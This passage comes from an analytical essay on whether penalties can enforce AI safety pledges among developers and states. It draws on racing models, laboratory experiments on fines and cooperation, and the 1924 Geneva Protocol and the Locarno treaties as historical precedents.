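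Fines have advantages over a return to racing that the arithmetic leaves out. They can be larger for serious breaches than for minor ones, and a court can return a fine imposed by mistake. Collecting a fine, unlike a return to racing, does not increase the risk to the public, so the enforcing party has less reason to hold back. But someone has to establish the breach and collect the money, and the company may contest both. Paying the fine to the rival would compensate it but also reward false accusations. Antitrust law may also prevent competitors from agreeing on fines, or even on a slowdown.

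A voluntary fine would not help either when the hazard is below 0.5, because neither developer would agree to it. If the public wanted them to slow down, a government would have to impose the penalty.

### Models in which the threat fails

The favourable result depends on developers being able to respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh contrast their work with static models, including a 2026 paper by de Mesquita and colleagues, in which each developer decides once how much safety to sacrifice. Such a developer can't threaten to respond to a breach, and it has an incentive to take risks to finish first. Other proposals use a more aggressive threat than a return to racing. Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025 and the AI Futures Project in 2026 described how the United States and China might hold each other to an agreement by threatening to sabotage or destroy data centres.

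Countries may also differ from the two evenly matched developers in the example. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The states' choices depend on how far ahead one of them is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad they think losing control would be. Four outcomes are possible:

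| Outcome | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause, because each fears catastrophe enough |
| Trust | Both prefer a joint pause, but each will race if it expects the other to |
| Preemption | Both race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the state behind races |

The trust outcome resembles the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where an agreement can settle what each side expects of the other. Preemption is most common when the states are nearly level, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model, level developers can pace together because each would notice and respond to a breach.

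Subversion is the hardest case for a trigger strategy. In this case, the leader is so afraid of catastrophe, and so likely to win anyway, that it prefers to pause even while the other state races. The state behind knows this, so it has no reason to believe a threat to resume the race. The New Indian Express places Amodei's plan in this category because the plan assumes that China will not stop and relies on export controls to keep China behind. A leader in that position would need a penalty that it could carry out without racing.

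## Laboratory experiments on penalties, trust and cooperation

The two formal models leave out people's trust and sense of duty, which a penalty could weaken. Economists and psychologists call this effect crowding out, and they have looked for it mostly in experiments where people play games for small sums of money. Penalties sharply reduced cooperation in some of these experiments. In others they raised it, and people who could choose came to prefer the groups that used penalties.

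### The public goods game and the trust game

In a typical public goods game, each of four players receives 10 units of money and decides how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.5 and divides it equally among all four, regardless of who contributed. Each unit put into the fund returns only 0.375 to its contributor. If everybody contributes everything, each player ends with 15, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 10. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the three end with 11.25 each, while the free rider ends with 21.25, which is 6.25 more than if all four had contributed everything.

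Many versions add peer punishment, in which players see what the others contributed and can then pay 1 unit to take 3 away from another player. If the three contributors each spend 1 unit punishing the free rider, the free rider loses 9, more than they gained by not contributing.

The trust game has two players, an investor and a trustee, who play once. *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism* (Fehr and Rockenbach, 2003) uses a version in which each player starts with 10. The investor sends any part of that to the trustee, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee chooses how much to return. If the investor sends all 10 and the trustee returns 20, both end with 20. If the trustee instead returns nothing, the trustee ends with 40 and the investor with nothing.

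### A fine that investors could threaten or forgo

Fehr and Rockenbach ran the game with 238 students in a lunch room at the University of Bonn. Each investor stated how much they wanted back. In one version, that was all they could do. In the other, they could also announce, when they sent the money, that the trustee would lose 4 units for returning less than the stated amount. Trustees in this version knew whether the investor had threatened the fine or chosen not to. The first 69 pairs behaved as follows:

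| | No fine available | Fine threatened | Fine available but not threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 24 | 30 | 15 |
| Sent by the investor | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Returned by the trustee | 7.8 | 6.0 | 12.5 |
| Share of the tripled sum returned | 41% | 30% | 48% |
| Investor's final earnings | 11.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

Investors who threatened the fine ended, on average, with less than the 10 units they started with. Those who chose not to threaten it had sent more money, which explains part of the difference between the two groups. After adjusting for the amounts sent and requested, Fehr and Rockenbach estimated that the threat reduced the sum returned by about 4.6 units.

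The threat's effect also depended on how much investors asked for. Returning two-thirds of the tripled sum gives both players the same earnings. When investors asked for that much or less, the threat lowered the share returned from 43 to 35 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they asked for more, it lowered the share from 60 to 22 per cent, and nearly half of the threatened trustees returned nothing. The exact percentages are unreliable because the 45 pairs were split into four small groups. Fehr and Rockenbach concluded that trustees resented a fine used to extract an unfair share, but mostly tolerated one that backed a fair request.

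The threat damaged goodwill, and the fine was too small to deter anyone who cared only about money. Investors who threatened it asked for roughly 14 units on average, so a selfish trustee would do better to pay the 4-unit fine and keep the 14.

In a second round of the experiment, with 50 new pairs, investors first saw charts of how earlier trustees had behaved with and without the threat of a fine. About two-thirds still threatened the fine, the same proportion as before. Fehr and Rockenbach attribute this to a desire to punish cheats even at a cost. Negotiators of an AI pledge might share this desire and insist on a penalty clause that reduces cooperation overall.

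Trustees returned the most when the investor could have threatened a fine and visibly chose not to. This result does not clearly support pledges like the White House accord, in which nobody proposed a penalty, because they are closer to the version of the experiment where no fine was available. An accord would reproduce the most successful condition only if one signatory had the power to penalise another and openly gave it up.

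### Late parents in Haifa

The best-known evidence of a fine backfiring comes from outside the laboratory. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks of observation, six centres chosen at random began charging 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected ten minutes late or more. A babysitter earned that much in 30 to 40 minutes. The centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week. Averaging the figures for each group gives these numbers of late arrivals per centre per week:

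| | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–8, fine begins | Weeks 5–16, whole period with fine | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini explain both results by what parents learned. The contract gave a closing time but no consequence for missing it, so a parent who was often late might have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. Once the centre posted a fine, parents had reason to think that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and they kept that belief after the fine ended. Their 1998 draft also considers that the fine may have changed how parents saw the teacher, from a generous person whose patience they should not abuse to someone providing a service with a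 price.

A small written penalty could deter breaches of an AI pledge or damage cooperation. A company that skips a test promised under the White House accord cannot predict the response. If the accord set a fine of $1 million, the company might treat the fine as the full cost of skipping the test and decide it could afford it. The drafters could reduce this risk by stating that the fine does not replace any other consequence, including expulsion.

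The Haifa result does not hold everywhere. When a French city began fining parents who collected their children late, lateness did not rise as it had in Haifa. The city had included parents in the working group on the scheme and justified the fine by the burden on staff. The fine increased with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the city could ultimately exclude the child. Any of these differences might account for the result. In an online survey about an imaginary day-care centre, American respondents also said they would be late less often with a fine and as often as before once it was removed, which fits ordinary deterrence. Their predictions about themselves are weaker evidence than what parents did. Gneezy and Rustichini never claimed that a fine always becomes a price, and thought a very large fine would probably have kept every parent punctual.

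### What people infer from a penalty

If everyone in a group keeps a promise while a penalty is in force, nobody can tell who would have kept it anyway. In *Undermining trust and cooperation*, Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006) argued that people therefore come to believe that others cooperate only out of self-interest. To test this, they removed the penalty. Participants who had played under it trusted their group members less than participants who had never had one. They also found that the penalty reduced cooperation where trust had initially been high.

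Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009) found a similar result in two laboratory experiments, where cooperation fell significantly after systems combining rewards and punishments ended. The fall alone proves little, because people who had cooperated only to avoid punishment would also stop once the punishments ended. But Chen and colleagues found that trust in others' cooperation also helped to explain the fall. An appeal to players' sense of morality raised cooperation as much as the sanctions did, and its effect was more likely to last.

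Penalties may be hard to withdraw for the same reason. In *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system* (2005), Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues found that people who had a sanctioning system strongly supported keeping it, whatever feedback they received about their group. They were also more pessimistic about what the group could achieve. If AI companies relied on a penalty for several years and a court then struck it down, they might trust each other less than if they had never had one.

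A weak penalty can also produce less cooperation than no penalty. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) found this in the first two of three studies of surveillance and sanctions, reported in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*. Their explanation is that a sanction leads people to consider whether cheating benefits them instead of whether it is right, and a weak sanction is too small to outweigh the benefit.

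Suppose, for example, that six out of ten signatories would keep a pledge out of duty and the other four would cheat. A weak penalty leads three of the dutiful six to weigh it against the gain from cheating and decide to cheat, so only three signatories keep the pledge. A penalty large enough to satisfy the deterrence condition would lead all ten to keep it, whatever their motives. Cooperation would therefore fall as the penalty rose from zero and recover only once the penalty exceeded the gain from cheating.

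Penalties can also push people towards forms of cheating that are not penalised. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006), in *When sanctions fail to increase cooperation in social dilemmas*, gave participants an alternative way to defect. The penalty was least successful among people who did not expect the others to cooperate, and it left their groups worse off. An AI pledge that fined companies for skipping a safety test, but not for running a careless one, would leave them a similar alternative.

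### Moving to the group that punishes

In the experiments on crowding out, participants generally could not leave a group whose rules they disliked. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes an experiment in which they could, first published in 2006 by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach. The 84 participants were divided into groups of 12 and played 30 rounds. Before each round, every participant chose one of two communities, then played a public goods game with the others who had chosen it, starting with 20 units each. One community had no sanctions. In the other, members could pay 1 unit to take 3 from a fellow member, or to give a fellow member 1.

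Only 37 per cent of participants chose the sanctioning community in the first round, and at first they earned less, an average of 38 against 44 in the other community. Members spent heavily on punishing low contributors. But the punishment worked, and from the fifth round high contributors in the sanctioning community earned more than free riders outside it. By the last round, 93 per cent of participants were in the sanctioning community and contributing almost everything they had, while contributions in the other community had collapsed.

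Gürerk and his co-authors found less second-order free riding, or leaving others to do the punishing, than economic self-interest would predict. Nearly two-thirds of the people who moved to the sanctioning community began punishing others immediately. They took heavy losses at first, but punishing cost them less as cheating became rare. Towards the end, high contributors who punished earned less than 2 per cent less than those who did not. In the race model of Han and colleagues, by contrast, punishers who lost too much speed died out.

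Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The results met all the preregistered criteria in Bologna, Nuremberg, Utrecht, Valencia and Zurich. In Oxford only 64 per cent of participants ended in the sanctioning community, and in Oxford and Warsaw its members did not earn significantly more than non-members in the last round. Participants did not show the initial reluctance seen in the original experiment. More than half in every laboratory chose the sanctioning community from the start, although it was still less profitable at first.

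Rewards did worse than penalties in these experiments. In Gürerk's second chapter, a community that could only punish performed as well as one that could both punish and reward. Cooperation in a community that could only reward began fairly high and then declined, and people used rewards mainly to thank others who were already contributing. In *When to Leave Carrots for Sticks* (Chugunova, Luhan and Nicklisch, 2020), participants could move between a rewarding and a punishing community. Most started in the rewarding community, but a substantial number later moved to the punishing one, where the threat of punishment alone kept contributions high. Han's model of pledges had favoured rewards, but in that model an institution gave them to everyone who complied.

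Gürerk's design makes the sanctioning community look more attractive than an AI pledge would be, because the community's common fund benefited only its members. A developer that refuses to sign an AI pledge can still take customers from those that sign, and it also benefits if they reduce the risk of disaster.

### Why punishment works better in some countries

Balliet and Van Lange (2013), in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation*, combined 83 comparisons of public goods games with and without peer punishment, involving 7,361 people in 18 countries. On average, punishment raised contributions by 0.77 standard deviations. Correcting for a probable shortage of published studies with weak results reduced this to 0.57. The effect was larger when the same players stayed together and when they played more rounds.

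The effect varied by country: it was 1.04 standard deviations in Switzerland, 0.81 in the United States, 0.03 in Russia and slightly below zero in Greece. One cause is antisocial punishment, in which players punish those who contribute more than they do. Balliet and Van Lange found that punishment worked better in countries where more people say in surveys that most people can be trusted. They suggest that people in these countries share a norm against free riding and expect others to enforce it, so those who are punished feel guilty instead of angry.

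This correlation explained about 11 per cent of the variation, and 12 of the 18 countries contributed one result each. In the data, Saudi Arabia has above-average trust, yet punishment did not help there. The finding also seems to conflict with Mulder and colleagues' result that penalties did most harm where trust was high, but the two concern different kinds of trust. A survey answer about people in general reflects the norms a player brings to the laboratory, whereas Mulder and colleagues examined trust in the members of one group. A penalty may work because a society already agrees on what deserves punishment, and still make the members of a particular group think less of one another.

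If cooperation depends on shared norms, players should do better when they can agree on a norm first. In *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation* (2018), participants could move between groups with different rules, and all rejected ordinary peer punishment when they had alternatives. Some preferred peer punishment in a group that could first agree on how much members ought to contribute. Others preferred a group that elected one member as a judge to do all the punishing. The two arrangements were equally efficient, and antisocial punishment almost disappeared under the judges. A pledge could have both features if it defined breach precisely and let its signatories choose an arbitrator, but the White House accord does neither.

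### Deposits paid on joining

None of these penalties was fully agreed in advance. Members of Gürerk's sanctioning community accepted that others might punish them, but nobody had fixed the offence or the amount. The experiment in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013) came closer. Participants first decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit, and then how much to contribute to a public good. If enough people joined, the agreement took effect, and members who kept their promise got the deposit back.

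The four-player game described earlier shows how this works, though its numbers are not from Cherry and McEvoy. Suppose the agreement takes effect only if all four players join, and each pays a deposit of 7 and promises to contribute 10. A member who breaks the promise gains 6.25 but forfeits 7, so nobody profits from cheating and each ends with 15. Refusing to join would stop the agreement and leave everyone with 10. If three members were enough, however, the fourth player could stay out and earn 21.25 while the members earned 11.25 each. Every player would then want to be the one who stays out, and a larger deposit would not help because an outsider doesn't pay it.

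McEvoy argues in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system* that penalties between sovereign states must both deter and be credible. A deposit makes a penalty more credible because whoever holds the money only has to keep it, rather than collect a fine from an unwilling government or company. Someone must still detect the breach and rule on it.

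A later experiment, reported in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017), found that the scheme remained highly effective when participants were unsure how much the public good would benefit them. Deposits helped even when they were too small to deter cheating. Cherry and McEvoy describe them as a coordination device. A player who sees the others pay to join has some reason to expect them to contribute, and may be more willing to contribute too.

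### Who sets the penalty and whom it serves

The size of the penalty cannot explain these results alone, because small deposits raised cooperation while small fines in Bonn and Haifa reduced it. The experiments also differ in who decided on the penalty:

| Experiment | Who chose the penalty | How large it was | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Rockenbach | The investor; only the trustee could pay it | 4, when the average request was about 14 | Lower |
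| Gneezy and Rustichini | The day-care centre, during the year | About 30 to 40 minutes of a babysitter's pay | Lower |
| Gürerk | Individual members, in a community they had joined | Enough to leave free riders worse off than average | Higher |
| Cherry and McEvoy | Part of an agreement that members joined voluntarily | Sometimes too small to deter | Higher |

In the two experiments where cooperation fell, one side imposed a penalty that only the other side could have to pay. In the other two, people joined an arrangement that applied equally to everyone in it. A penalty in an AI pledge would normally be of the second kind, so the first two experiments are weaker evidence against it than they first seem.

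People who volunteer for a penalty may also be more cooperative already. In the first round of Gürerk's experiment, those who chose the community with sanctions contributed 12.7 units, and those who chose the one without contributed 7.3. Fear of punishment may explain some of that gap, but some probably arose because more cooperative people chose sanctions. If so, part of the benefit comes from separating willing cooperators from unwilling ones, which helps signatories who want to know whom they can rely on.

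A penalty can look unfair even if it applies to every company on the same terms. For example, the leading developer might propose a fine for any company that trains a model above a certain capability, and set the limit just above its own best model. The rule would mostly hold back companies trying to catch up, which might see it much as the trustees in Bonn saw a fine attached to a greedy request. The review *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations* (2006), by Mulder, van Dijk and De Cremer, adds that the harm from sanctions depends partly on how much people trust the authority that applies them.

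How often the parties use the penalty also matters. Punishment in Gürerk's experiment was frequent and costly until the threat alone was enough, and members of a new pledge might give up during that stage. He found that telling participants how earlier groups had fared made them join sooner and reduced the early losses. The waived fine in Bonn worked without being used, but each pair played only once, so trustees could not test in later rounds whether a generous investor would stay generous.

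### From students to companies and states

The Bonn investors earned an average of €4.32 for about half an hour, and most players in the public goods experiments were young adults, typically students. By contrast, an AI developer that breaks a pledge may gain billions of dollars, and its lawyers and directors will have considered the decision first. If such an organisation already weighs gains against losses, a penalty has less sense of duty to crowd out, and the deterrence condition matters more than the penalty's psychological effects. But much of a company's safety work depends on employees who believe in it. They could respond as the parents in Haifa did if management began treating a safety test as a cost to weigh against a fine.

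The players were also anonymous, while AI companies are few, well known and in constant contact. This contact should make penalties more effective, since Balliet and Van Lange found larger effects among players who stayed together. Lo Iacono and colleagues caution that they set the costs of punishing arbitrarily, and that nobody knows how high those costs could go before the sanctioning community lost its advantage. Spending 1 to remove 3 is cheap compared with what a company might lose by pausing a joint project or suing a competitor.

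Some direct evidence on states comes from international environmental agreements. Monitoring and enforcement provisions do not appear to deter countries from joining these agreements, and countries join more readily when an agreement offers assistance or a way to settle disputes. However, many of the monitoring and enforcement provisions may be too mild to deter anyone, so they are weak evidence of how governments would respond to a severe penalty.

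The experiments are least informative about whether penalties make people less open about their breaches. In the public goods and trust games, the experimenter showed each player exactly what the others had done, and in Haifa the teachers recorded every late parent. Nobody could conceal a breach, turn away an inspector or keep quiet about an honest mistake. The results therefore cannot settle whether a penalty that makes companies keep more promises would also make them disclose fewer failures.

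## The Geneva Protocol of 1924 and the argument over automatic sanctions

Governments spent much of the 1920s arguing over whether penalties for starting a war should be automatic. The League of Nations, which began work in 1920, was based on collective security, under which all members act together against any member that attacks another. Its founding treaty, the Covenant, already included a penalty agreed in advance for starting a forbidden war, but members could easily avoid imposing it. The Geneva Protocol would have removed most of the ways to avoid it. The Protocol never came into force, so it cannot show whether automatic sanctions deter attacks, but it does show how governments responded when they had to decide whether to accept them.

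### Article 16 and the right to judge a breach

The Covenant did not forbid all wars. *The Geneva Protocol* (Miller, 1925), a legal study by an American who had helped to draft the Covenant, reprints its text. Members promised to take serious disputes to arbitration, a court or the League's Council, and to wait three months after the decision before fighting. They also promised never to attack a state that complied with an award or with a unanimous Council report. If the Council was divided, either side could go to war once the three months had passed.

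Article 16 set the penalty for going to war in breach of these promises. The other members agreed to immediately cut off all trade, finance and personal contact with the offender. The Council had to recommend what armed forces each member should contribute, and it could expel the offender.

Members soon disagreed about who would decide that a breach had occurred. *Economic Sanctions and International Security*, a law review article written just after the Locarno treaties of 1925, recounts the debate. Carlo Schanzer of Italy and Edvard Beneš of Czechoslovakia thought it dangerous for each state to decide for itself when to begin a blockade, and Beneš wanted the Council alone to decide. The Dutch delegate, with British support, successfully argued that each state should remain free to judge for itself.

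Under the League's resolutions of October 1921, which a newspaper reprinted in 1935 as *Economic Sanctions*, each member had to decide for itself whether a breach of the Covenant had occurred. A member that neglected its duties under Article 16 would itself be breaking the Covenant, but a government that did not want to impose sanctions could avoid them by finding that there had been no breach. The Council could only recommend a starting date and a joint plan, and it could let some states delay.

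Small states had good reasons for wanting this freedom. Sweden feared that a great power under blockade might occupy a smaller neighbour to protect its own supplies. In Switzerland, 15% of residents were foreigners, and the original Article 16 cut off relations between nationals of different states, so obeying it could have started an economic war inside the country. Punishing an aggressor would have harmed these states much more than a distant one.

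Even so, the threat sometimes worked. When Yugoslav troops crossed into Albania in 1921, the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, asked the League to call a Council meeting and agree on measures under Article 16. Yugoslavia withdrew, and Bunk's *Beyond / Comparison* counts this as one of two occasions before 1935 when the threat of economic sanctions deterred an aggressor. Two years later Italy, a permanent member of the Council, bombarded and occupied the Greek island of Corfu. The League did not apply Article 16, and Greece paid Italy an indemnity. Article 16 had the same wording both times, but Italy was far more powerful than Yugoslavia.

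### The treaty that failed in 1923

The League's first attempt to strengthen the penalty was the Draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance of 1923, which promised military help to victims of aggression so that states could safely disarm. Eighteen governments approved it in principle. Critics objected that it guaranteed no particular reduction in armaments, provided no way to settle the disputes that lead to war, and allowed states to form alliances within it.

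Britain's Labour government rejected the draft in July 1924. According to Henderson (1925), who represented Britain at Geneva that autumn and later defended the Protocol in the House of Commons, the main objection was to military assistance under a prearranged plan and to the automatic use of partial alliances. The British naval staff had also advised that Britain would need a larger navy to carry out the treaty properly, even though the treaty was meant to promote disarmament.

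In September 1924 the British and French prime ministers, Ramsay MacDonald and Édouard Herriot, asked the League's Assembly to try again. Its committees wrote the Protocol in less than four weeks, and 48 members unanimously recommended it to their governments. The earlier draft had exchanged security for disarmament, and the Protocol added arbitration. Beneš and the Greek jurist Nikolaos Politis wrote the official commentary, which Miller also reprints.

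### How the Protocol would have worked

The Protocol was meant to settle every dispute peacefully. If the Council failed to reconcile two states, either could demand arbitration, and the Council would choose the arbitrators if the states could not agree on them. If neither state asked for arbitration, the Council could settle the dispute by a unanimous vote that excluded both parties. If the vote was not unanimous, the Council had to send the dispute to arbitrators it chose. A state that lost and refused to comply might face economic sanctions, but the Council could order force against it only if it went to war.

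Compulsory arbitration could not, however, be used to revise a treaty or change an existing border. A state that resented its borders under the 1919 peace settlement would therefore have given up the right to fight over them without gaining a court that could change them. Henderson admitted that this was a more substantial criticism than most. He replied that the Covenant already let the Assembly advise members to reconsider outdated treaties, and that the Protocol left this power unchanged. But advice was a weak substitute for arbitration, and the penalty would have fallen mainly on states that wanted change, however fair their complaint.

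The drafters also had to decide how the League would identify an aggressor once both sides were fighting. Beneš and Politis explained the dilemma. If the Council had to be unanimous, one member could leave the victim without help. If a majority was enough, a state might have to punish a country that it believed innocent. They solved this with a presumption. Once fighting had begun, a state counted as the aggressor if it had done any of the following:

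- refused the peaceful procedure or rejected its result;
- broken the Council's interim orders, such as an order not to mobilise;
- ignored a ruling that the dispute concerned the other state's domestic affairs, without first bringing the matter to the League.

Only a unanimous Council could overturn the presumption of aggression, so a single dissenting vote now left the presumption in place instead of blocking a condemnation. If ten members vote and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of siding with the attacker, a Council that must be unanimous to condemn the attacker will fail to do so about 40 per cent of the time. Under the presumption, the attacker escapes only if all ten side with it. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over a similar question, whether a great power should be able to veto its own punishment.

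If the presumption did not apply and the Council could not agree, the Council had to order an armistice, whose terms it could set by a two-thirds vote. A state that refused or violated the armistice became the aggressor, so nobody had to establish who fired first. An AI pledge could also presume a breach when a developer turns away the agreed evaluator, so that its rivals need not prove that it skipped a test. But an innocent party may have a good reason to refuse. Beneš and Politis accepted that risk because they thought a strong presumption was enough without certainty.

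Once the League had identified the aggressor, the Council had to call on the signatories, without another vote, to impose sanctions. Each signatory then had to help "loyally and effectively", as far as its geography and armaments allowed. According to the commentary, a state could still decide how to meet this obligation, but no longer whether it had one. In Miller's reading, Britain could choose to send five destroyers or the whole fleet, but could not in good faith refuse to send even a gunboat. The aggressor would pay for the damage and the military operations as far as it was able, but would keep its territory and independence.

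| | Covenant, after the 1921 resolutions | Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| If the Council is divided over a dispute | The parties may eventually go to war | Arbitrators decide |
| Who identifies the violator | Each member for itself | A presumption, a unanimous Council, or the violator's own refusal of an armistice |
| Economic sanctions | A duty, once a member finds a breach | A duty, once the Council calls for them |
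| Armed force | The Council recommends contributions | A duty to help, with the amount left to each state |
| Specific penalty for failing to help punish | None | None |

As the table's last row indicates, the Protocol's sanctions were not fully automatic. Beneš conceded in the commentary that a state that failed to help would face no sanction, though he insisted that it would have broken its word. The Protocol therefore still allowed second-order free riding.

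The Protocol also allowed the Council to send investigators if one state complained that another was secretly mobilising, and the signatories promised to cooperate fully with them. A state under investigation would have known that an adverse finding could lead to action against it. Because the Protocol never took effect, nobody learned whether governments would have let the investigators in despite that risk.

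Finally, the drafters made the penalty depend on disarmament. A conference planned for June 1925 had to adopt a plan for reducing armaments before the Protocol could take effect. If the members then failed to carry out the plan, the Protocol would lapse. This protected states that feared disarming without receiving help and states that feared promising help to heavily armed neighbours. But nothing obliged the conference to agree on a plan. The League's disarmament conference did not meet until 1932, and it failed, so the Protocol might not have taken effect even if Britain had ratified it.

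### Chamberlain's refusal and the replies to it

A Conservative government replaced MacDonald's in November 1924. On 12 March 1925 its foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told the Council that Britain could not sign or ratify the Protocol in its present form. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa had also declined, according to the Press Association's cabled account, *Geneva Protocol*.

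Chamberlain's most practical objection was that an economic boycott might have had incalculable power if every country took part, but some powerful economies had not joined the League. The largest was the United States. Its 1921 peace treaty with Germany, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, provided that no League action would bind the United States without its express consent. An aggressor that could still buy American goods would suffer less from a boycott. To stop that trade, Britain's navy might have had to intercept American ships, which would have made punishing the aggressor much more dangerous.

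Henderson assured the Commons that British governments would always decide when and how to use the navy. He had also planned a reservation to keep disputes over British naval operations on the League's behalf out of the international court. These safeguards protected Britain's control of its fleet but did not make a blockade less likely to provoke the United States. That risk was a sound objection, and a similar one applies to AI companies that agree to stop supplying a rival that breaks a pledge while other suppliers remain free to sell to it.

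Chamberlain also thought it unwise to fix rules for every circumstance in advance. He argued that the League would give up the discretion other tribunals had, and that its penalty for barbarous aggression might be too light because it might be able only to ask for money. Beneš partly answered this objection in his commentary, noting that the League could also demand guarantees against another attack. The drafters had ruled out annexation so that a war to enforce the Covenant would not become a war of conquest. Such a limit can make a penalty easier to accept, since a state that might one day face it knows that some losses are ruled out.

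In the Commons on 24 March, Chamberlain extended the argument to the Protocol as a whole. "I profoundly distrust logic when applied to politics", he said, adding that a second dome would not make St Paul's Cathedral safer (Hansard, 1925). He also complained that the drafters had written rules for the whole world in less time than Parliament would spend on an electoral reform bill. MacDonald and Herriot had agreed on a formula but not on its meaning, because the British expected it to replace local alliances and the French expected to keep theirs. This suggests that quick drafting, which helps voluntary pledges attract signatories, is riskier when a penalty depends on the wording.

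Chamberlain's best-known objection was that the new emphasis on sanctions had changed the League's spirit by suggesting that its main work was no longer friendly cooperation but "organising for war, perhaps on the largest scale". This is close to the psychologists' argument about crowding out. Henderson replied that the description fitted only if one ignored the provisions for arbitration, since states that used them would never need the sanctions. He was right about the text, much of which concerns settling disputes. Chamberlain was predicting its effect on governments, but he gave no example from the League's first five years in which the threat of sanctions had damaged cooperation.

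Chamberlain did not want a League without penalties either. He told the Council that without some scheme of sanctions, the League would be as insecure as a civilised society without magistrates or police.

### Would states that doubted the Covenant have trusted the Protocol?

Chamberlain's last argument was that the Protocol was unlikely to achieve its main purpose, which was to persuade nervous states to disarm. The Covenant would already protect its members if everyone kept it, but these states doubted that others would. Chamberlain could not see why they would trust a second promise from the same governments.

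Beneš and Politis thought the Covenant had two loopholes. States could ignore the Council's recommendations, or the Council might fail to agree that anyone had committed aggression, leaving every state free to do nothing. In their view, even a small opening for the use of force would make the whole system collapse. Vague duties would encourage an aggressor to count on confusion among other states.

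Each side described a different reason why sanctions might fail. In the deterrence condition, q is the chance that the others punish a breach they have detected. It equals the chance that they agree on the aggressor multiplied by the chance that they then act. Suppose these chances are 50 and 40 per cent, so that q is 20 per cent. A perfect test for identifying the aggressor would double q to 40 per cent, which would also double the expected penalty. If members instead agreed 90 per cent of the time but acted in only 10 per cent of those cases, the same test would raise q only from 9 to 10 per cent.

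Nobody knew which pair of numbers was closer to the truth. The Corfu crisis supports Chamberlain's case, since the attacker's identity was not in doubt, but the long argument over the 1921 resolutions suggests that many governments valued the freedom to disagree. Beneš's admission that nobody would punish a state for failing to impose sanctions also strengthens Chamberlain's case, because the Protocol could define the duty without making governments willing to carry it out.

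The Protocol's supporters also faced uncertainty over whether it created a new duty to use force. To reassure the British, Henderson told the Commons that it did not. Miller, who did not have to reassure them, thought it introduced the first definite military commitment into the League system, apart from whatever Article 10 of the Covenant might already require. On Henderson's reading, the Protocol gave frightened states little more protection than they already had, but Miller's reading gave British ministers reason to hesitate before signing.

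France and the states with exposed borders cared more about the protection. Beneš explained that a state whose main cities lay near a frontier could not reduce its army in return for trade restrictions that might take effect after an invasion. Many states would need to know what military help to expect before they went to a disarmament conference. Aristide Briand, France's representative on the Council, warned that states would gradually return to settling disputes by force if they abandoned the Protocol's principles, but he offered to discuss improvements. Henderson also preferred to amend the Protocol rather than reject it. Chamberlain answered in the Commons that very little of the Protocol would remain once every government had added its changes and reservations.

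Small states disagreed about automatic sanctions, depending on whether they expected to need them or to bear the burden of imposing them. Sweden and Switzerland had worried about that burden in 1921, while Czechoslovakia worried about being attacked.

Participation fell sharply as the commitment became more binding. Although 48 members had recommended the Protocol, only 16 had signed it when Miller finished his study, and only Czechoslovakia had ratified it. The Press Association's *Protocol Rejected* reported that even its strongest supporters admitted it would be worthless without Britain and the Dominions. Britain refused partly because of the sanctions, but Chamberlain also objected to universal compulsory arbitration and to rules written for land powers, so the episode does not show how many states would have joined if the drafters had removed only the sanctions.

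### Locarno, a smaller and firmer promise

Chamberlain proposed instead to supplement the Covenant with special arrangements for particular dangers, because the states most directly affected would be most likely to act. The Locarno treaties of October 1925 put this into practice. Germany, France and Belgium promised not to attack one another and confirmed that the Rhineland, a border region of Germany, would have no troops or fortifications. Britain and Italy promised to help the victim if any of the three broke these promises.

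Britain thus accepted in a narrow treaty much of what it had refused in a universal one. This suggests that it objected less to agreeing on a penalty in advance than to having no limit on where it might have to impose one. The narrower promise left Czechoslovakia and Poland exposed, since they got arbitration treaties with Germany and a French promise of help, but no British guarantee.

The treaties also prepared for Germany to join the League. *Economic Sanctions and International Security* explains that the Locarno powers agreed to interpret Germany's duties under Article 16 in line with the Protocol's article on sanctions. Miller had thought that article's clause about geography and armaments obliged Britain to send at least a gunboat. The same clause now reassured Germany, which was largely disarmed, that it could do less than others.

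In March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland. The Locarno treaty required its guarantors, Britain and Italy, to help immediately in a flagrant case, but only after each had decided that the act was unprovoked aggression requiring immediate action. Neither used force. Chamberlain had argued that states that doubted the Covenant would also doubt the Protocol. The same doubt proved justified for Locarno, even though Britain had a direct interest in the outcome.

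### Outlawing war without a penalty

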